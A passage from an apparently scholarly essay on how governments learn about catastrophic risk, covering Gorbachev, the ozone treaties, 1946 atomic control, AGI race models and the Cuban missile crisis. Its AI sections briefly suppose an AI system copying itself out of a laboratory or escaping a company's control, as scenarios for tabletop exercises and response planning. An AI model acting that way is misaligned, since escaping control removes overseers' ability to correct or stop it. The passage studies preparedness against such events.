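The evidence about what Mikhail Gorbachev believed is better. After he became Soviet leader in March 1985, he came to reject the idea that his country could make itself safe by making others less safe. In *Political learning by doing* (1994), Janice Gross Stein argued that he could learn partly because he had few fixed views about security and was open to experts. He also had a strong motive to learn, because he wanted to reform the Soviet economy and needed a calmer world to do it. He learned by trial and error, acting and then watching how others responded.

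Earlier Soviet leaders had sometimes talked privately with researchers, but Gorbachev set up groups of specialists from research institutes, ministries and the press, and met them often. His interpreter told Stein that Gorbachev made almost no major decision without expert advice. Stein contrasts him with Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984. Andropov's government reviewed the war in Afghanistan, and one adviser thought Andropov had concluded that the war had no military solution. But the review left the basic assumptions of Soviet security policy unchanged. In Nye's terms, Andropov's learning was simple and Gorbachev's was complex.

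The political scientist Jeff Checkel traced these ideas to IMEMO, a Moscow research institute with links to two of Gorbachev's main advisers, Aleksandr Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov. Checkel argued that the ideas needed to redirect Soviet foreign policy already existed in the 1960s, but that Soviet institutions kept them from the leadership for two decades. Experts in a centralised state may therefore wait a long time for a leader who will listen, though they can gain influence quickly once one does. In a more open system, experts can get a hearing more easily, but they have to compete with many others for influence.

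Sceptics reply that Gorbachev had no choice, because the Soviet Union was falling behind. Stein answers that decline did not dictate any particular response. In 1983 the CIA expected Soviet nuclear forces to keep growing, with little restraint from economic and political pressures. A different leader facing the same decline could have kept building up those forces.

Stein is also careful about the evidence that Gorbachev's beliefs changed. One study of his speeches classed him as a traditionalist until March 1985 and an ardent reformer from then on. Stein notes that Soviet politicians were not free to say what they thought before they reached the top, so the speeches may make the change look more sudden than it was. The private interviews are more useful, although Gorbachev and his advisers gave them after the events and had reputations to protect.

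The rules also changed in 1987, when Gorbachev and President Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated an entire class of nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019. No single disaster caused this change, as Gorbachev was already rethinking Soviet security when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. But he did learn from failures, including a long war. His case therefore supports gradual learning, but it doesn't show that a government can learn when everything seems to be going well. The leaders of an AI programme that keeps producing better products and larger profits would have fewer reasons to ask for a second opinion.

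### Organisations that take advice without learning from it

Experts may persuade a leader and still fail to change the organisation that has to carry out the policy. Ernst Haas distinguished organisations that learn from those that merely adapt, and he described two ways of adapting. In "incremental growth", an organisation adds one task after another without changing how it makes decisions. In "turbulent nongrowth", its members stop agreeing on what it is for. He put UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, in the second category for its whole history.

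Even so, part of UNESCO learned. Haas and Haas found that its environmental staff were less caught up in the deadlock at the top and worked with scientists who did not take close instructions from governments. They created the Man and the Biosphere Programme, which studied how people and their natural surroundings affect each other. A technical unit might likewise learn about AI inside a deadlocked UN, though it would have little power to make others act on what it learned.

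Organisations that learn also have to divide problems sensibly. Officials like to break a problem into pieces that existing departments can handle with existing routines, and so they lose sight of the connections between the pieces. If they insist that everything is connected to everything else, they cannot act at all. Haas and Haas recommended that an organisation keep the most important connections and set the others aside for a while. A body that gave cyberattacks to one office and biological weapons to another could easily miss an AI system that helped with both.

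An organisation that has learned can teach its members, but they may copy its conclusions without understanding the reasoning. Many developing countries based laws on the World Health Organization's recommended limits for exposure to chemicals. Haas and Haas considered this more often imitation than learning, although it could protect workers just as well. A small country could adopt a sound AI standard in the same way, but its government might drop the standard more readily under pressure, since nobody there could explain why it mattered.

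### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the best test of gradual learning, because scientists predicted the damage long before anyone observed it. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

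In 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and a few other countries did the same. Treaty negotiations under the UN Environment Programme began in 1982. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs, largely because European governments opposed cuts.

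Less than two months later, in May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The ozone hole therefore cannot have prompted the Vienna Convention. Whether it prompted the Montreal Protocol is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had relied on models of global ozone loss and had not discussed Antarctica, because scientists did not yet know what had caused the hole. The aircraft measurements that linked it to chlorine came out two weeks after the negotiations ended. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied that the hole influenced the talks anyway, because the delegates had all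 heard of it and it made precautions seem much more reasonable.

Litfin is probably right that the ozone hole helped. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any cuts, and thirty months later they agreed to cut CFCs by half. But in 1986 a large international scientific assessment also appeared, and DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. No one can separate the effect of the hole from the effects of these two events.

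Even if the ozone hole was decisive, it was so only because of earlier research. Without the 1974 theory, thin ozone over an almost empty continent would have been a puzzle for specialists, and no one would have known which gases to restrict. Scientists also found the hole through measurement rather than through a disaster, which fits Peter Haas's point that research can produce its own shocks.

The agreement does well on all three tests. Governments and companies that had doubted the theory came to accept it. The rules changed in 1987 and became stricter as the evidence improved, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified both treaties.

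Peter Haas notes that atmospheric scientists who worked for industry stood by their conclusions even when these went against their employers' immediate economic needs. Company experts can therefore belong to an epistemic community, at least if they are free to publish what they find. This is directly relevant to AI because companies employ many of the leading experts.

### Learning from events that hardly happened

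Ozone scientists could test their theory in a laboratory and then take measurements in the atmosphere. Researchers studying a catastrophe that has never occurred have much less evidence. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations learn when they have so little past experience.

An organisation can learn more from the events it has experienced. Investigators can reconstruct a single incident in detail, recording what people knew and decided as well as how the incident ended, and can ask people in different positions to interpret it. March and colleagues suggest that organisations can also study "near-histories", such as two aircraft almost colliding, and hypothetical histories, which people construct in simulations and exercises.

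An outcome alone is weak evidence of the risk, because other outcomes were possible. Suppose that a procedure leads to disaster once in every hundred uses. An organisation that has used it twenty times has an 82 per cent chance of having seen no disaster, and it may conclude that the procedure is safe. If near misses occur once in every ten uses, the same organisation has an 88 per cent chance of having had at least one, so it will probably discover that something is wrong if it counts them.

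These methods can also mislead. A near miss can reassure people as easily as it alarms them, and in a simulation the designers' assumptions determine much of what the players learn. If two governments rehearse an incident in which an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory, and the designers assume that staff notice within an hour, both governments will conclude that they would have time to respond.

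An organisation may also agree on a lesson that is false. March and colleagues distinguish valid knowledge, which helps people understand and predict events, from knowledge that is merely stable and shared. They do not promise that their methods will produce either. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) add that research on rare events has tended to leave out politics by assuming that everybody wants valid knowledge and that it then becomes shared. In an international body, some members may prefer a lesson to stay in dispute. For example, a government whose company caused an AI incident would gain from an inquiry that reached no conclusion.

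Individuals have trouble with rare events even when nobody is trying to confuse them. According to *Perspective—Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, they fall back on wishful thinking and existing beliefs, and are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. The article adds that people and organisations rarely learn effectively from rare events, but can benefit a good deal if they work at it. Gorbachev, who came to security policy with few commitments, worked at learning by repeatedly asking people who knew more.

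### Whether experts succeed only where interests allow

A critic could accept all of these cases and still argue that experts made little difference. Perhaps they only gave governments and companies good reasons for what they would have wanted to do anyway. In the United States, the president's economic advisers concluded that the benefits of restricting CFCs far exceeded the costs, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons.

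Peter Haas himself concluded that the distribution of power still strongly limits what experts can achieve. One contributor to his special issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economists who helped Britain and the United States plan the post-war economy. He found that their agreement influenced policy only on questions fairly removed from political controversy. Governments may also consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong.

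But the objection holds only if governments know what their interests are before anyone advises them. The United States had an interest in restricting CFCs, but its government had no reason to act on it until chemists worked out what the gases did. The government's advisers could compare costs and benefits only because scientists had estimated how much ozone would disappear and how many people would develop cancer as a result.

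Company interests also depended partly on what people expected governments to do. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986, with regulation in prospect again, it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Substitutes did make the treaty easier to accept, as the critic says, but the prospect of a treaty, which rested on the science, made them worth developing.

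This reply works only where people are unsure what is good for them. If two governments fully understand a danger and each still expects to gain by taking the risk, another scientific assessment will not help. Only part of the dispute over AI is of that kind. Whether a country would gain by being first to build a very powerful AI system depends on whether anyone could control it, which is partly a technical question. A government that became convinced nobody could control such a system would see its interests differently, even if it remained just as selfish.

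### Learning in the absence of shocks

Governments and companies that want to avoid a catastrophe may still fail to act together because none of them knows what the others would do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) illustrates this with experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know how much warming would trigger it, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each doubted that the others would pay enough. Research that narrowed down where the danger begins could therefore help people cooperate, even if it did not make them more afraid.

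Mengesha argues that societies should try to prevent AI shocks, learn as much as possible from those that happen, and learn "even in their absence". The safety policies of the leading AI companies deal only with prevention. Each policy sets thresholds for a single company, requiring certain safeguards before it releases a model with a certain dangerous ability. The policies contain no agreed response to an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to make itself more powerful, or to a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biological laboratories. The people in charge would therefore be discussing such a crisis with one another for the first time while it was happening.

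Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would keep a library of possible incidents, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant incident, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find that an AI company was counting on its cloud provider to cut off a runaway system within minutes, while the provider planned to conduct a legal review first. Officials would test the plans in regular tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imaginary incident, and the authority would update the library after every exercise and real incident.

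Joint rehearsals would apply the methods of March and colleagues to several organisations at once. Each organisation would also learn what the others meant to do, which it could not find out by rehearsing alone. This is close to shared learning, and it would not require participants to agree on how likely a catastrophe was, because an optimist and a pessimist can both say what they would do if a model escaped.

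No one has yet shown that such a registry would work, and Mengesha describes how it could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might lobby to keep awkward ones out. Officials might mistake a filed plan for the ability to carry it out. Companies also benefit from keeping their intentions vague, because it leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha therefore proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and having companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when they said they would.

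Mengesha considers a single worldwide scheme unrealistic while the great powers mistrust each other, and proposes starting with national registries, agreements between pairs of friendly countries, or groups of companies. These would use compatible procedures so that they could join up later. This would be useful but would leave out the governments that most need to know each other's plans. The American and British governments, for example, could rehearse together for years and still not know what the Chinese government would do if a Chinese model escaped, or whether it would tell them.

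## The view that interests, not ignorance, are the obstacle

Governments can understand a danger and still decide to live with it. Realists, who explain world politics by power and self-interest, think governments often have good reasons to, because nobody protects a state that falls behind. A prudent government therefore keeps whatever advantage it has and distrusts promises it cannot enforce. If realists are right, most of what governments learned from a better scientific panel or a frightening AI incident would not change what it makes sense for them to do. The deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, in which hardly any powerful government gains by accepting limits, could then persist no matter how much good information governments had.

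### Learning or adjustment

Realists also have an explanation for cases that look like learning. Kenneth Waltz argued that states that ignore the balance of power suffer for it, and that others copy the states that do well. Policies can therefore change without anyone reconsidering anything, which Levy calls structural adjustment. Outsiders see the same cancellation whether a government drops a missile because it has run out of money, which is adjustment, or because officials now think the missile makes war more likely, which is learning.

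Even a real change of belief may explain very little about policy. Levy points out that if leaders revise their estimates as the evidence dictates, their beliefs have no independent effect, because anyone who knew the evidence could have predicted the policy. Beliefs explain the most when people with the same information and incentives reach different conclusions.

To tell learning from self-interest, Levy suggests comparing politicians in power with those out of it, officials from different ministries, or firms that depend on the world economy to different degrees. If their opinions follow their positions, interests probably explain those opinions. If people in the same position disagree according to what they have studied or lived through, learning is more likely. For AI, one could check whether researchers revise their estimates of the danger when they leave a company for a university.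 One could also look at when governments change their policies. A government that slows down after alarming test results, while its place in the race stays the same, has probably learned something, whereas one that starts to favour limits only after falling behind has probably just adjusted its policy to its new position.

Realists have trouble explaining Reiter's study of small powers, which found that wartime experience predicted alliances far better than the level of threat did. Leaders' statements about history are weaker evidence of learning, because leaders also use history to win arguments. The political scientist Jack Snyder thought Truman cited Munich to win support for his policies, while Levy thinks Truman believed the comparison.

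### The failure of atomic control in 1946

The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control strongly supports the realists, because ignorance of what the bomb could do cannot explain the failure. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill that an arms race could follow the war. In April 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, told President Truman that such weapons might eventually destroy modern civilisation. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki then showed everyone what a single bomb did to a city. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution, which the Soviet Union supported, set up a commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons.

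Two months later, a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report argued that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear programmes, because the same plants could make material for power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving governments with the safer work. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its soil, other countries would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before it had a usable weapon.

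Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In June Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He added to the original plan a demand that violators face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

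Each proposal would have required the other side to give up its protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to outsiders while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's plan, with no reliable way to check on a Soviet programme. The Soviet Union did have a programme, and its first reactor started up on 25 December. A few days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

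Stated beliefs about war had changed a great deal by then, but the rules had not. Realists can also explain why later talks did better. By the time the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972, both had large arsenals, so neither had to surrender a monopoly. But an account that uses interests to explain both failure and success is hard to refute unless someone specifies the interests beforehand.

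### Fear of the weapon and fear of the rival

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why great powers repeatedly fail to treat threats to humanity as a common security problem. His dissertation covers atomic control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014, according to the abstract reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

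In the jargon of Sears's field, leaders "securitise" an issue when they persuade an audience that it threatens survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. Sears called it macrosecuritisation when they do this on behalf of all humanity. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Within each of them, some people argue that a technology endangers everyone and that states should restrain it together, while others argue that the danger is a rival getting it first and that the nation must stay ahead. When the second view wins, Sears argued, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared threat.

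He thought three things decide which account wins: the stability of the balance of power, the aims and influence of the domestic groups promoting each account, and leaders' own beliefs about threats. The first two look unpromising for AI, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the wealth of the companies involved.

The Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence that great powers will act in the common interest than it first appears. They agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, but President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they had little military value to a country with nuclear ones. The treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

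*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) complains that scholars have neglected failed attempts of this kind and explained them ad hoc. Sears at least offers one theory for several failures, though three cases are too few to show how much each of his three conditions matters. His theory also includes leaders' beliefs, so he did not think power alone determines the outcome.

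### A race in which the size of the disaster does not matter

Fear of a rival can coexist with great fear of a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan (2026), uses a model first circulated in December 2025 to show that a race may continue no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be.

Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost, *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and produces a prize, *V*, of which the follower gets a share, *S*, and the leader gets the rest. If the system is not safe, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

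Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A state wants to deploy first if leading has a higher payoff than following. The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. As long as the follower's share of the prize, *S*, is less than half, a state gains by leading once the prize, *V*, exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), whatever the value of *D*. If its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, a state that holds back still faces the same risk of disaster and gives up the larger share of the prize.

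Suppose that the winner takes everything, the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 8, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect to lose 12 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but leading is better than following by 8. Now suppose that a warning shot convinces both states that they would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The leader can then expect to lose 32 and the follower 40, so leading is still better by 8.

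Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In this example, the region runs from 10 to 35 before the warning shot and from 10 to 60 afterwards. States are no more willing to deploy than before, but they now expect to lose by deploying over a wider range of prizes.

A warning shot can speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, even though at most one of them can be right. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent. Each then believes the risk of disaster is ten percentage points higher if its rival goes first, which adds a tenth of *D* to the gain from leading. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

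| What each state believes | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe costs 100; both systems equally safe | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| Catastrophe costs 200; both systems equally safe | −32 | −40 | 8 |
| Catastrophe costs 100; rival's system less safe | −12 | −30 | 18 |
| Catastrophe costs 200; rival's system less safe | −32 | −60 | 28 |

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive because its ability to retaliate deters its rival. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, therefore, the more reason both sides have for caution. If AGI resembles the race Tan describes, the Cold War is too optimistic a precedent for it.

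Knowledge about the probability that a system is safe matters even in Tan's model, because an unsafe system produces no prize and so the probability does not cancel out completely. If both states came to believe that any system had only a 30 per cent chance of being safe, the expected prize in the example would fall to 6, which is less than the cost of deployment, and neither would want to lead. With a prize of 1,000, however, that chance would have to fall below 1 per cent before they stopped. People who expect AGI to bring almost unlimited power would be very hard to discourage in this way.

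### When new knowledge matters again

The cancellation depends on the leader and the follower suffering equally. If the leader's loss from a failure were 50 greater than the follower's, perhaps because the leader's infrastructure failed first, leading in the original example would be 2 worse than following. Evidence about who would suffer more could then change the decision.

Tan would create such a difference deliberately, by requiring a developer to post a large deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2*D* for the leader to take full account of both states' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could afford this if *D* is the loss from global ruin, but thinks smaller sums would still help. The scheme would be harder to apply to states, because anyone able to make a great power hand over such a deposit would already have solved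 much of the problem.

Beliefs about whose system is safer can also slow the race. If a warning shot led a state to believe that its own system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's had an 80 per cent chance, the saviour premium would become negative, and following would beat leading by 4. The effect of an incident therefore depends partly on whose system failed and whether the other side sees the failure as a warning about its own system.

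Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. They could then weigh the full harm of a catastrophe when deciding whether deployment was worthwhile at all. A treaty could promise the follower a share, but the follower would have to trust the leader to keep that promise after becoming far more powerful. The assumption may also be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

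The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if you do not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) drops this assumption. It models two countries that choose simultaneously between normal (cautious) and accelerated development. If either accelerates, each suffers the same loss. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's expected payoff by 20, before subtracting the loss. If the loss is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best to accelerate whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is 30, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does best to be cautious too.

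Learning that the danger is greater can therefore change the game, but does not guarantee restraint. Once a country expects its rival to accelerate, it will bear the shared harm whatever it does, so that harm does not affect its choice, as in Tan's model. The two models differ less about catastrophe than about what each side expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race a trust dilemma, which both sides could escape if each believed that the other would hold back.

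*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Its formulas allow a rough estimate of how worried governments would have to be before they paused. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses may still win later, and safely. If two equally capable states were in a winner-takes-all race, and both were fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, each would pause if the other did once it thought losing control was about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause while the other raced, it would have to think losing control was about nine times as bad. Between those levels, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. If the winner's advantage were half as large, the two figures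 would fall to about 0.3 and 4.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real risk. Two members of the team also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The model still shows that a government can favour a moratorium for entirely selfish reasons.

Real developers can also react to each other over time, rather than making a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the more advanced firm's technology moves further ahead of safety research. The loss is shared, as it is for Tan, but here the leader reduces the risk if it slows down while its rival is still behind.

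When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, both racing and mutual restraint can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Evidence that disaster is more likely could therefore move the firms from a race to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

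Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if rivals detect cheating quickly enough, and inspections could speed up detection. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm the race while neither side is close to deploying, but warns that a state that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

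### How beliefs shape interests

The ozone talks gave reason to doubt the realist view that governments' interests do not depend on what they learn. Nobody has yet observed what the winner of a race to build AGI would gain, or how much of that a follower would get. A government has a strong interest in racing if it thinks coming second means permanent subjection, but a much weaker one if it expects the loser to catch up within months.

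American officials faced a similar uncertainty in 1946. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had suggested in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A four-year monopoly was worth much less than a twenty-year one, so American leaders who accepted the shorter estimate had more reason to trade the monopoly away. Their willingness might not have been enough for an agreement, because Stalin had his own reasons to want a bomb and gave little sign that he would admit foreign inspectors.

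In *Ideas do not float freely*, Risse-Kappen makes a broader version of this argument about the end of the Cold War. He argues that realist theories cannot explain the specific content of the change in Soviet foreign policy, because how leaders understand their state's interests depends on their ideas as well as on the state's circumstances.

This reply gives experts and negotiators something to work on, but it does not mean that learning will produce restraint. Governments would also see their interests differently if they had evidence that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else. A government that believed this evidence would probably race harder.

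## What the Cuban missile crisis taught, and to whom

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that neither government wanted. Within a year they set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Responsible Statecraft (2022) calls the crisis the start of the most successful effort in history to reduce nuclear dangers. If that is right, two rivals learned without suffering a catastrophe. But some of the reforms had begun before the crisis, and several of its worst moments stayed secret for decades.

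### What the leaders did not know

On 16 October President Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was building launch sites in Cuba for nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. His military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and prepare an invasion. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles. Six days later Khrushchev agreed. In return, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

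*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) recounts that Kennedy privately told his brother Robert that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even. Kennedy was guessing, and he did not know what an invasion force would have met. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and that American intelligence never detected them. Roughly a hundred were tactical weapons, which Soviet troops could have fired at ships or at soldiers on the beaches. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of them only decades later.

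The Americans were also hunting four Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In his account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft flew twenty or thirty metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired their cannon, and destroyers cut across the submarine's path. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, later said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway with his equipment, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back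 and calmed him down.

Accounts of that night differ. In the version the Lawrence Journal-World reported in 2002, Arkhipov told Savitsky that they could not fire because the hull had not ruptured. Ketov was not on board, and in his own account, Arkhipov avoids the question of whether Savitsky meant to use the weapon.

The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962, and the public heard nothing of it until 1995. The two governments therefore drew their lessons in 1963 without what may have been the most instructive event of the crisis. AI developers could have the same difficulty with near misses, because the people who know most about an incident are often the ones it would embarrass.

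### What Kennedy and Khrushchev learned

Khrushchev and Kennedy both knew before the crisis that nuclear war would be terrible. Khrushchev recalled that when he became head of the Communist Party and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, quotes this recollection as evidence that each side had learned about the bomb's power separately, largely from tests and models of the hydrogen bomb. Kennedy had told the UN in 1961 that mankind must end war or war would end mankind. This knowledge did not stop Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba or Kennedy from risking war to get them out.

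The crisis taught Kennedy and Khrushchev how easily they could lose control of events. In a private letter on 26 October, Khrushchev compared the two governments to people pulling on a rope with a knot in it, who might tighten the knot until neither could untie it. The next day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed over Siberia. Kennedy wrote on 28 October that events had been nearing a point where they could have become unmanageable. Glaeser (2025) looks for lessons for present-day rivalries and focuses partly on this loss of political control over forces in the field.

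Kennedy and Khrushchev also each discovered that the other was frightened and would make concessions to avoid war. This was diagnostic learning in Levy's sense. It was also close to shared learning, because they described their fears to each other in letters.

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy drew policy conclusions from the crisis in a speech at American University. Scientific American's *Threats of War, Chances for Peace* quotes his argument that both sides had an interest in halting the arms race, and that even the most hostile nations would keep treaties that served their own interests. Kennedy also said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war. Khrushchev had faced something like that choice eight months earlier. He told an American envoy that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, and Soviet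 newspapers printed it in full.

Neither of the two men who learned these lessons stayed in office for long. Kennedy died in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because of Cuba. After that, what they had learned could influence policy only through the people and arrangements they left behind.

### Reforms that were already under way

The hotline is the reform people most often credit to the crisis. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and two days later he had his acceptance read on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, which began working that August.

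Nye traces the hotline to worries about accidents and managing crises. The idea was older than the missile crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had urged a direct link for several years, and both governments had included better communication between leaders in disarmament proposals they presented in Geneva earlier in 1962. The crisis made a neglected proposal urgent, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

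New controls on the weapons themselves owed even less to the crisis, because a routine inspection had prompted them without any emergency. In December 1960 members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop anyone from taking them. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who was on the tour, pressed for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent people from arming a weapon without a code. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the crisis.

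### Nye's five areas of nuclear learning

In 1987 Nye divided the superpowers' nuclear relationship into five areas and found a different degree of learning in each. His 2011 article describes four areas in which the two governments' beliefs converged, but leaves out the fifth, the structure of the forces each side thought it needed for deterrence. Nye's definitions of simple and complex learning correspond to this history roughly as follows.

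| Area | What the governments came to believe or do | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Neither side could win a nuclear war; Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared this in 1985 | Complex, since avoiding war came to outrank victory; shared |
| Control of weapons | False alarms and accidents could start a war; the hotline came first, then talks on accidents and on incidents at sea in the early 1970s | Mostly simple, since the goal stayed the same; shared |
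| Proliferation | Exports for peaceful purposes could help other countries build bombs; cooperation began in the mid-1960s | Partly complex, since both gave up some exports and influence; shared |
| Arms race stability | The race was volatile, costly and risky; agreements came in the 1970s | Mixed, since each side accepted limits while still competing; partly shared |
| Force structure | Each side kept its own ideas about which weapons it needed | Mostly simple; little of it shared |

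The superpowers cooperated early on proliferation because neither wanted more nuclear states. Miller notes in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?* that Washington feared in 1960 there might be as many as 25 within five to fifteen years. Knowledge still mattered, because governments had at first believed they could safely promote civilian nuclear power abroad. Nye describes how this policy helped provide India with materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion.

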